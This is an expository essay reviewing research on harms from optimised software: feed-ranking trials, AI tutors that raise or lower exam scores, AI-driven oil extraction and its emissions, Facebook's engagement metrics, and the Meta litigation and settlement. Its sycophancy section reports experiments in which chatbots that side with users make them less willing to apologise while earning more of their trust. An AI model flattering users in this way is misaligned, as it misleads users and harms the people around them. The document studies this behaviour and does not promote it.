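Someone who dislikes the other party more just after reading a tweet may no longer feel that way a few hours later. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms but felt about as hostile to the other party as users who kept the algorithmic feed. In a companion trial, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which reduced the political news they saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

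This is good evidence that switching off the algorithm for one person does not quickly make that person more tolerant. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm's effect on a country. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking can change what people write. If angry posts spread further, politicians and newspapers learn to write angrier posts, which then also appear in the chronological feed. A trial that changes the feed of a few thousand people does not change those incentives.

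Turning an algorithm off may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some issues, but users who switched the other way didn't become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. A change of opinion isn't a harm in itself, and hostility between the parties didn't change in either direction. But the asymmetry is a reason for caution about the 2023 trials, which mostly switched off an algorithm that people had used for years.

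A more targeted change did affect hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gave 1,256 X users a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, the extension moved posts expressing contempt for opponents or for democratic rules either up or down the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. Although the effect was small and the trial was short, the results show that hostile posts can change feelings towards the other party. The earlier trials suggest that a chronological feed is a poor way to remove such posts, since it also contains plenty of them.

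### When help with practice lowers the exam mark

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the mathematics trial described earlier, in which a plain chatbot raised practice scores but lowered unaided exam scores. The trial took place in Turkey in autumn 2023 and covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three school years. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied the chatbot's answers, including wrong ones, onto their practice sheets and still felt they had learned as much as their classmates.

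The exam came at the end of the same lesson, so this trial measured the later harm within about an hour. It shows that students learned less from a practice session, but not how much they would have forgotten or caught up by the summer. Teachers had also given the second tutor correct solutions to the problems, so some of its advantage over the first probably came from making fewer mistakes, not only from its hints.

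Two trials since then have found that AI can raise unaided scores. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Some classes in each school were randomly assigned to use Gemini's "Guided Learning" feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, a teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. These students' scores rose by 0.26 SD relative to the other classes on tests written and run by an outside organisation. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, and Google was testing its own product, though it had registered its analysis plan in advance.

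Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2%. Students who began with stronger mathematics gained more. If the relationship is linear, a student who started about 1.3 standard deviations below the average, roughly the bottom tenth of the class, gained nothing. Teachers in the comparison classes had received the same training, which makes the trial fairer than most, but their students didn't get the same routine of pair work and discussion, so some of the gain may come from that routine. Google itself says the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

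The other trial is much larger. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics, data and business subjects, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. University teachers designed their own AI tools with technical help from the researchers. Some built tutors that asked questions before giving answers, and others had students interview an AI playing a company's customer or manager. Classes were randomly assigned to use the tools at once or wait a term. On exams taken without AI, usually on paper in a supervised room, scores rose by 0.32 SD. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, also worked on this one.

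The comparison classes carried on as before, so the trial measured the combined effect of using AI and redesigning the course around it. A teacher who spent as many hours improving exercises without AI might also have raised marks. Each AI class used a different tool, and the trial was too small to show which kinds worked.

In Li and colleagues' trial, student satisfaction did not detectably change, and the estimate was slightly negative. In the Turkish trial, students who had learned less did not notice. A company that chose between tutors by student ratings could therefore have missed both the harm in the Turkish trial and the benefit in Li and colleagues' trial.

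### A tutor that hardly anyone used

The most alarming recent result, and the hardest to interpret, comes from a trial at the University of Maryland. The university was considering giving a GPT-4o assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and the provost asked for a trial first (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In the autumn of 2025, 15 of 30 instructors were randomly chosen to add the assistant to their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, though the evidence for this was weaker. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students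 whose parents hadn't been to university.

Unlike the Turkish students, these got no clear benefit at first either. Their homework scores stayed the same or fell.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that the paper reports that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant. About 40% of those students opened it only once. If they accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the very bottom. The fall in participation would require an absurd drop of about 6 SD per student.

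So the assistant must have affected students who never used it, or something else lowered the grades. Instructors may have taught differently because they expected the assistant to answer questions. With only 30 instructors, the two groups of 15 may also have differed by chance in how strictly they marked or how much online work they set. Bartanen thinks many of the paper's main claims are unsupported at best. That seems right for the claim that using the assistant harms learning, but the trial still gives universities reason to think that offering such a tool may not help.

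The assistant was also set by default to answer questions directly rather than guide students towards an answer. Only two instructors had the guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues found that 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% for practice or test preparation, and under 1% for feedback on a student's own work.

### What separates the good results from the bad

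| Trial | Length | How students used the AI | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | A few lessons | Often asked it for the answer | −17% |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor with safeguards | A few lessons | Worked from hints | No detectable loss |
| Liu and colleagues | One term | Mostly didn't; otherwise asked for information | −0.37 SD |
| Google | Eight weeks | In pairs, in lessons that a teacher led | +0.26 SD |
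| Li and colleagues | One term | With tools their own teacher had built | +0.32 SD |

The good results come from trials in which students had to do the thinking, either because the tool held back answers or because a lesson was built around it. The safeguarded tutor in Turkey ran on the same GPT-4 as the harmful one, so newer models don't explain the pattern. Access alone seems to do little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to Khan Academy's practice exercises, for two years. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and often just sent an answer. Students' gains were similar to those from practising on Khan Academy without AI.

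A student who wants to finish homework quickly will prefer a tool that gives answers. Developers who compete for that student have little reason to build one that doesn't, unless a school or parent chooses the tool. In the Sierra Leone trial, the teacher chose it, and 69% of students used it for at least the 12 hours the trial had asked for.

Few of these trials last long enough to test whether the effects grow. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. If AI caused that loss, a one-term trial would have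 measured only part of it.

But these students weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Strömberg and colleagues compare students who started using it at different times, which removes fixed differences between them, such as ability. The comparison would still be biased if students turned to AI just as they began to lose interest in school. Selection can also make a tool look better than it is. In Arizona, students who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a state test than similar students who used it less. But as Barshay notes, keener students might have scored higher anyway.

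Randomised trials also tend to lose their comparison group over time. In Li and colleagues' trial, the waiting classes got their own AI tools after one term. Even without the official tutor, a student can open ChatGPT at home. A two-year trial would need schools willing to withhold a tool from some pupils while others used it.

### Flattering advice and a month of company

A chatbot that flatters its users can damage their relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants considered a quarrel, which in one experiment came from their own lives, and received advice from an AI that either readily sided with them or didn't. Those who got the flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.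 They also rated the advice more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

This is the pattern in the coal example, on a domestic scale. The user is pleased and the developer gains a returning customer, while some of the harm may fall on a sister or flatmate who never spoke to the chatbot. However, the experiments measured what participants intended to do just after the advice, and didn't survey the other people in their quarrels. Some participants may have been right about their quarrel, in which case being more willing to apologise would have been no improvement. The results do support the warning by Denton and colleagues about chatbots that take the user's side.

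*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, covered a longer period. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT every day and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. At first, the voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence.

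The study's best-known finding is that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end. But the study didn't randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone in the study also had a chatbot, so the study can compare voice with text but can't show whether having a chatbot for a month is better or worse than having none. A trial that paid some regular users to stop, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook, would answer that question much better.

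### Costs to people who aren't using the system

The trials so far mostly measure harm to users. One way to measure harm to other people is to give the AI to one group and study its effects on another. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish schools a GPT-4o tool and let the others teach as usual. Most of the teachers who had the tool used AI to write lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools, according to *Efficient ≠ Good*. Students whose teachers had the tool were 0.11 SD less motivated and found the courses less enjoyable and less interesting.

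That is an external cost, though small on average. But FutureEd reports that scores on standardised final exams also fell among students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial. A headteacher who looked only at how fast staff prepared lessons would have missed this.

Social media is harder to study in a trial, because one person's use can affect everybody else's. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook while their friends stayed on it. The trial compared people who left with people who stayed, but couldn't compare either group with people in a world where nobody used Facebook.

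In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They also asked how much students would have to be paid, or would pay, for everyone at their university to deactivate, themselves included. The questions involved real money, which gave students a reason to answer honestly.

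In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that users would need to be paid an average of $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while others stayed. But users would have paid $28 and $10, respectively, for everyone to leave. The difference between the two valuations is the cost of being left out.

| Average value to a user over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
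| Using it, compared with leaving alone | +$59 | +$47 |
| Using it, compared with nobody using it | −$28 | −$10 |
| Leaving alone, compared with nobody using it | −$87 | −$57 |

Economists usually value a free product by the measure in the first row, which makes TikTok look very good for its users. This measure is misleading because TikTok's popularity makes life worse for anyone without it, who misses out on jokes and plans. Part of the $59 would compensate students for missing out. Many students therefore keep using an app they would rather didn't exist, and each is right to do so as long as the others do.

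People can be caught in this trap without being impulsive or mistaken, unlike in the self-control problem in *Digital Addiction*. A daily limit on one student's phone would leave that student out of the conversation. A school-wide ban might let pupils use their phones less without being left out, and some might be grateful for it.

The valuations have weaknesses that a trial of actual deactivation would not. Few students have lived on a campus without TikTok, so they had to imagine what they were pricing. They may have been embarrassed to admit that they wanted everyone to keep scrolling. They were also pricing the whole product, so their answers don't separate the loss caused by an algorithm that maximises viewing time from the loss caused by any app that all one's friends use. A university could find out more by randomly choosing whole halls of residence to leave TikTok for a month and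 measuring how everyone there got on.

Even that would cover only people who are alive to take part. The students put a price on four weeks of their own lives and had no reason to factor in how a habit formed at 19 might affect the children they have at 35.

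## What is known about AI in oil, gas, mining and fishing

Harm to later generations leaves physical records, such as barrels pumped, coal burned and fish landed. Oil, mining and fishing companies already use AI to extract more or to extract at lower cost, so they are the closest real counterpart to the coal example. The companies' records cover their own gains much better than anyone else's losses.

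### Finding and pumping oil

To look for oil, companies send sound waves into the ground and turn the echoes into a three-dimensional image of the rock, which used to take about a year. Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution* cites the Boston Consulting Group as reporting that AI can cut this to about two weeks. The IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could lower the cost of drilling new wells in the United States by about 30% and add 8% to 20% to the country's recoverable oil.

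Companies also use AI to steer drills and run wells. World Oil reported in May 2026 that ExxonMobil points to autonomous drilling off Guyana as a sign of where exploration is heading. The most useful figures from an operator come from Devon Energy, an American producer, in an article by the AAPG, an association of petroleum geologists. Devon injects gas into some wells to lighten the oil so that it rises more easily, and AI continuously adjusts the amount of gas. In a pilot, this raised production by 3% to 5%. Devon also cut its drilling costs by 12% in about a year by combining AI with better well designs and a method of fracturing two wells at once, so it is unclear from that figure how much AI contributed.

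The AAPG article describes the overall gains so far as not huge, but the Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted* reports a 25% improvement in Devon's production after the company began monitoring its rigs with machine learning. The two figures may describe different projects. The smaller one is safer to use because it comes from Devon's own managers and concerns a pilot of one system.

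The largest figures are forecasts, and some have little to do with AI. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, estimates that existing fields could yield between 470 billion and more than a trillion extra barrels. According to the AAPG article, it used AI to match each field with the 100 most similar ones, then estimated how much more oil each would produce if its operator adopted the best methods already in use elsewhere. Recovering that oil would take ordinary engineering, but Inside Climate News presents the lower number as oil that companies could reach by using AI tools.

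Kurs' *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects AI to add about 5% to the oil and gas that companies can technically recover. The figure may not be about AI, because the trade publication UGCenter had already reported the same 5% from an older IEA study of digital technology in general.

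Mining companies use similar methods to look for ore. KoBold Metals trained models on old seismic surveys and drill cores from the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, and used them to decide where further surveying would reveal the most. In working mines, software schedules trucks and predicts when machines will break down. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 its driverless trucks hauled iron ore at about 15% lower cost than trucks with drivers. Fewer public figures exist for coal, so data on oil are better evidence about the coal example.

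### From extra barrels to extra carbon dioxide

As with coal, some of one company's extra oil only replaces oil that other companies would have sold. A simple formula allows for this:

added emissions = extra barrels × (1 − share displaced from other producers) × carbon dioxide per barrel

Suppose AI helps a company pump 1 million extra barrels, half of which displace other producers' oil, and each barrel releases 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The added emissions are 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.43 = 215,000 tonnes. They would be 430,000 tonnes if the extra oil displaced nothing, and 43,000 if it displaced 90%.

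The amount of carbon in a barrel of oil varies little, and the company may know how many extra barrels it pumped. The displaced share is disputed because it depends on how much oil other companies would have pumped otherwise, which nobody can observe. Economists have to infer it from how buyers and producers respond to prices. Extra oil lowers the price slightly, so buyers use more and other producers pump less. If a 1% fall in price makes buyers use a% more and other producers pump b% less, the displaced share is roughly b/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.2, half the extra oil displaces other oil. If b is 0.6 instead, the displaced share is three-quarters and the added emissions in the example fall to 107,500 tonnes.

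Both responses change over time. A well that is already running keeps running when the price falls a little, but over ten years companies cancel projects and drivers buy bigger cars. A group of exporters that cuts production to defend a price could displace nearly all of the extra oil. AI may bring up oil that would otherwise have stayed underground, or it may only bring it up sooner, in which case first-year emissions overstate the lasting addition to the atmosphere.

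Estimates of the emissions from a contract between Microsoft and XTO Energy, part of ExxonMobil, depend on these assumptions. In 2019 Microsoft announced that its sensors and cloud software could raise XTO's output in the Permian Basin, in the American south-west, by 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) converts this forecast into 6.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, assuming that wells are out of service 15% of the time. It subtracts nothing for displacement and assumes that customers burn all of the oil, whereas Nextjournal's *What's the carbon footprint of that oil and gas AI contract?* assumes that they burn 81% of it.

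| Assumptions about the XTO oil | Added carbon dioxide in 2025 (million tonnes) |
|---|---:|
| None displaced, whole barrel burned | 6.7 |
| Half displaced, whole barrel burned | 3.3 |
| Half displaced, 81% burned | 2.7 |
| 90% displaced, 81% burned | 0.5 |

Roussilhe and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, because shale oil takes more energy to extract than conventional oil. But every row in the table depends on a supplier's sales forecast having come true. The researchers acknowledge that their examples don't show that digital technology generally increases oil production.

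### The campaign over enabled emissions

Environmental groups have objected for years to technology contracts that help companies find or produce more fossil fuel. Greenpeace (2020) called on Microsoft, Google and Amazon to end theirs. Holly and Will Alpine left Microsoft and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign in 2024. They use "enabled emissions" to mean the additional emissions from fossil fuel production that technology makes possible.

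The Enabled Emissions Campaign's *Hold Big Tech accountable for enabling the fossil fuel industry* claims that the extra emissions from two Microsoft projects, one for Exxon and one for Chevron, equaled 334% of Microsoft's own emissions in 2023. Roussilhe and colleagues' figure for the Exxon project, XTO, is about 43% of Microsoft's 2024 total, and it already leaves out displacement. For the two projects to reach 334%, either the Chevron project would have to add several times more emissions than XTO, or the campaign must have used a much higher estimate for Exxon.

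Reddmonitor's *Microsoft won't save the planet* reports that Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has defended the contracts by asking who would benefit if the company stopped working with oil producers, and answering that nobody would. This is partly an argument about displacement, which applies to software as well as oil. If Microsoft withdrew and Amazon sold XTO an equally good system, the same oil would come out of the ground. If the replacement were worse or came two years later, Microsoft's withdrawal would make some difference. Withdrawing would probably cost the technology industry little, since Roussilhe and colleagues find that only about 2% of the sector's sales went to oil and gas between 2000 and 2022. The private gain in Grace's argument about foreseen harm is therefore small for the industry as a whole, though one supplier may still value a large contract.

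In August 2026 the Alpines published a study in *npj Climate Action* with Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev, an economist at Purdue University. They used a computer model of the world economy that estimates displacement from changes in prices and demand instead of assuming a fixed share. In the model, yearly emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide when AI spread at about the same pace in fossil fuels and renewable energy, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. That is 1.2% to 4.8% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024.

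Fossil fuels still supply more than 80% of primary energy, so the same percentage improvement has a larger effect there than in renewables. Oil companies can also apply AI to existing fields, while much of the growth in renewable energy requires new plants and power lines. Kurs reports that emissions would have risen by 0.6 to 2.4 billion tonnes without AI's help to renewables, which offset only part of that increase. To keep emissions level, renewables had to improve by 4% to 5% for each 1% improvement in fossil fuel productivity. Holly Alpine told Axios that across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI brought no productivity gain to fossil fuels (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

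The 64 scenarios are all runs of one model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 64 independent studies would be. The results also depend on how much AI is assumed to improve each industry, and much of the information on that comes from companies and consultancies with a commercial interest. Devon's pilot gives a rough sense of scale. If AI raised world oil output of 100 million barrels a day by 3%, and half of the extra oil displaced other oil, it would add about 0.24 billion tonnes of emissions a year. That is half of the study's lowest estimate, although the study also covers gas and coal.

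Another model, in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), suggests a much smaller effect. In it, an unexpected 1% improvement in the productivity of non-renewable energy lowers fuel prices and raises emissions, but extraction grows by only about 0.03%. The effect has the same direction in both models because fuel becomes cheaper, but its size remains very uncertain.

According to Public Citizen, the increase in emissions from fossil fuels alone, before subtracting AI's help to renewables, is 3.3 to 13.3 times the emissions of data centres. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts data centre emissions at around 180 million tonnes a year, so the net increase of 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes is 2.6 to 10 times as large. Even at the lowest ratio, the debate about AI's electricity use would leave out the larger part of AI's effect on the climate.

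In the study, charging for carbon reduced the increase but didn't eliminate it. Kurs reports that AI still added about 0.7 billion tonnes a year at a carbon price of $80 a tonne, and 0.1 billion at $308. As with the coal tax, some of the extra fuel may be worth its full cost, so the remaining increase doesn't show that carbon pricing fails.

### Emissions that AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions from extraction itself. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, expects AI to cut energy use by 5% to 10% at its pilot sites. Microsoft works with the consultancy Accenture on software to find and repair methane leaks. Methane traps about 85 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years, so repairing leaks limits warming in the near term. The Alpines' model leaves methane out, so it excludes both this benefit and any extra leaks from higher production.

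The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil and gas trade group, told Axios that its members are producing more energy while reducing emissions. Emissions from their own operations can fall while emissions from burning their oil grow. Suppose extracting a barrel releases 0.05 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and AI software cuts those emissions by 10% at a field producing 100 barrels. That saves 0.5 tonnes. If the software also raises output by 3 barrels and half of them displace other oil, burning the rest adds about 0.65 tonnes. With 2 extra barrels, it would add 0.43 tonnes, and the software would slightly reduce emissions overall. A company that reports only the cut in extraction emissions therefore doesn't show whether the software raised or lowered total emissions.

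The potential savings outside the oil industry are much larger. The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI in industry, transport and buildings could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Researchers at the Grantham Research Institute and the firm Systemiq estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions from power, transport and food by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, according to the LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*. Savings on that scale would exceed even the Alpines' highest estimate of the harm.

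Those are estimates of what AI could do if people adopted it widely for these purposes. The IEA sees no current momentum that would ensure such wide adoption, and warns that people might cancel the savings by, for example, switching from trains to self-driving cars. Its 2026 report found that the energy industry's adoption of AI was still slow and fragmented, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Slow adoption would also limit the extra oil. But oil companies have a commercial reason to extract more oil even without a climate policy, whereas some savings will happen only if a government requires or pays for them.

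The Alpines' model also leaves out AI breakthroughs in clean energy. If AI helped make fusion or long-term energy storage cheap, the extra oil might matter much less. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised on the study, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone would anticipate and model such advances.

### What better equipment did to fish

The evidence from fishing covers a longer period, but it concerns technology in general. Sonar, satellite navigation, stronger engines and better nets produced most of the gains in the historical records, long before crews could use modern AI to predict where fish would be.

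The average rise in catching power mentioned earlier, 3.2% a year, is easy to miss in any one season. But at that rate, a fleet of 100 licensed boats can catch as much as 137 of the original boats after ten years, and 188 after twenty, from the same stock of fish. To hold the fleet's catching power steady, a government has to retire about 3% of the boats every year. If it counts only boats, it will not detect the increase.

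Better equipment can also hide the damage. Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992, after the stock collapsed. Scientists had estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because crews had become so good at finding the remaining schools. The fishery's quotas were too high, partly because scientists had overestimated the stock.

Cod in the Barents Sea, which also supply Norway's Lofoten fishery, fared better. Norway and Russia share quotas there, and the stock recovered from a low point around 1990 to very high levels in the early 2010s, even though boats kept improving. Management was only partly responsible, since warmer water also helped, and the stock has since declined. Still, the recovery shows that better equipment need not deplete a stock if governments set a low enough limit on the catch.

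### What people still control

The record on AI in extraction is shorter than the one for fishing boats. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* notes that many of AI's effects on energy companies are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies. Oil companies have also used powerful computers for decades, and owned 11 of the world's 500 fastest in 2000, so there is no clear period before AI to compare against. An operator could learn more by randomly choosing which wells get a new system first. This would measure how much extra oil the system produces, but not how much of that oil replaces what competitors would have pumped, because the comparison covers only the operator's own wells.

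In the documented cases, people still limit what the software can do. Devon's software adjusts the gas going into a well, but people lease the land, obtain the permit, pay for the drilling and can switch the software off. Devon's and XTO's records show no sign that their software has gained the resources and control that the coal thought experiment requires. These cases resemble the version of the experiment in which a company stays in charge and expands because each improvement is profitable.

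People also choose what the software should increase. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), two experts give their opinion, without measurements, that developers who optimise for output alone disregard environmental limits when they design a model. An operator could instead instruct the same software to maximise output without exceeding a cap on leaks and energy use. Such a cap would not cover the carbon dioxide that customers release when they burn the oil, so limiting that would take a tax or a limit on production.

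## Company records and court cases on social media feeds and chatbots

Outsiders rarely learn how a company chose which metrics its software should increase, or whether anyone objected. They know more about social media companies than about most others, because former employees, journalists and courts have published some of the companies' internal documents. These documents can show what staff knew about a harm and how much their managers would give up to reduce it, which an experiment can't.

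### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (the company now called Meta), announced that the site would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". People would see more from friends and family and fewer videos to watch passively, and Zuckerberg expected them to spend less time on the site. He had already accepted a drop in use in late 2017, when showing fewer viral videos and other changes cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user.

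Facebook also had a commercial reason for changing its ranking. Citing internal documents, the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, which worried staff. The new ranking gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, adjusted for how close the people were.

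The software predicted how likely each viewer was to do these things. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.2 points. If the same viewer has a 2% chance of liking a post that insults the mayor and a 2% chance of writing a long comment under it, that post scores 0.62 points and ranks higher.

The proxy therefore counted a quarrel as a meaningful interaction. Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation and hostile or violent posts were unusually common among reshares. European political parties told the company that they had changed what they published, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Trials that change individual users' feeds do not measure this effect on what parties publish.

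Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed, and that any ranking system risks promoting some objectionable posts. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think the company pushes anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts. These replies are fair answers to the charge that Facebook caused or wanted political division, but they don't address the narrower charge that its ranking made division worse and that staff told managers so.

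However, the documents are only those that Frances Haugen chose to copy and give to the Journal and US authorities. Haugen, a product manager, believed the company put profit before safety. Someone else might have copied memos about harms that Facebook had quietly fixed. The Polish figure is also a party's own estimate, and politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their tone.

### What the fixes cost

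In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that the ranking stop favouring posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. The company did this for civic and health posts. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov told colleagues afterwards that Zuckerberg doubted the change could go much further and wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Managers were thus judging the fix by the same proxy that had caused the problem. In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts.

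In another fix, Facebook trained a model in 2020 to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world" and showed people fewer of them. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, New York Times, 2020) reported that the first version worked but that people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that didn't have this effect.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that a Facebook employee warned in 2017 that rewarding reactions such as the angry-face emoji might encourage abuse and clickbait. Facebook reduced the emoji's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. Greed doesn't explain the three-year delay very well, since the change didn't measurably reduce use. Managers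 seem to have assumed a trade-off between safety and engagement without checking whether it existed in this case.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury considered a claim by a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as KGM, that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and found that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation. Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, and describes the companies' fault as a failure to warn of the risks.

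US law generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so KGM's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial for undisclosed sums. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies that went to trial appealed in July.

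Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta has to pay 70% of the compensation, which brings its total to $4.2 million. Meta takes in that much in about 11 minutes, based on its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. One such verdict gives Meta no reason to redesign anything, but thousands of people have brought similar claims. If 2,000 of them each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion.

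### The settlement with the states

Meta soon agreed to pay about that much. In August 2026 it went on trial in Oakland, California, against four states that accused it of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. Eight days later it settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the settlement as a court judgment the same day, so its terms are binding.

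Reported totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mainly because Texas made a separate $1 billion agreement, which Meta (2026) includes in its figure. By Meta's account, about $12.7 billion is certain and $5.3 billion depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. Several of the design rules also depend on what those two companies do.

| | Terms as agreed | If YouTube and TikTok accept similar terms |
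|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Duration of these two rules | Five years | Ten years |
| Total payment, including Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, and interrupt them with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content. Even under the stricter daily limit, a teenager who divides the time equally between Facebook and Instagram could still spend two hours on them.

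The settlement's default limits probably matter most. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that during the trial, the states accused Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, of publicly promoting the "Take a Break" feature although very few teenagers used it. The settlement's option to switch to a feed without personalised recommendations has the same weakness, because teenagers must choose it themselves unless a parent requires it. Infinite scroll, in which a feed never ends, remains. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, but Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the public is unlikely to see the data.

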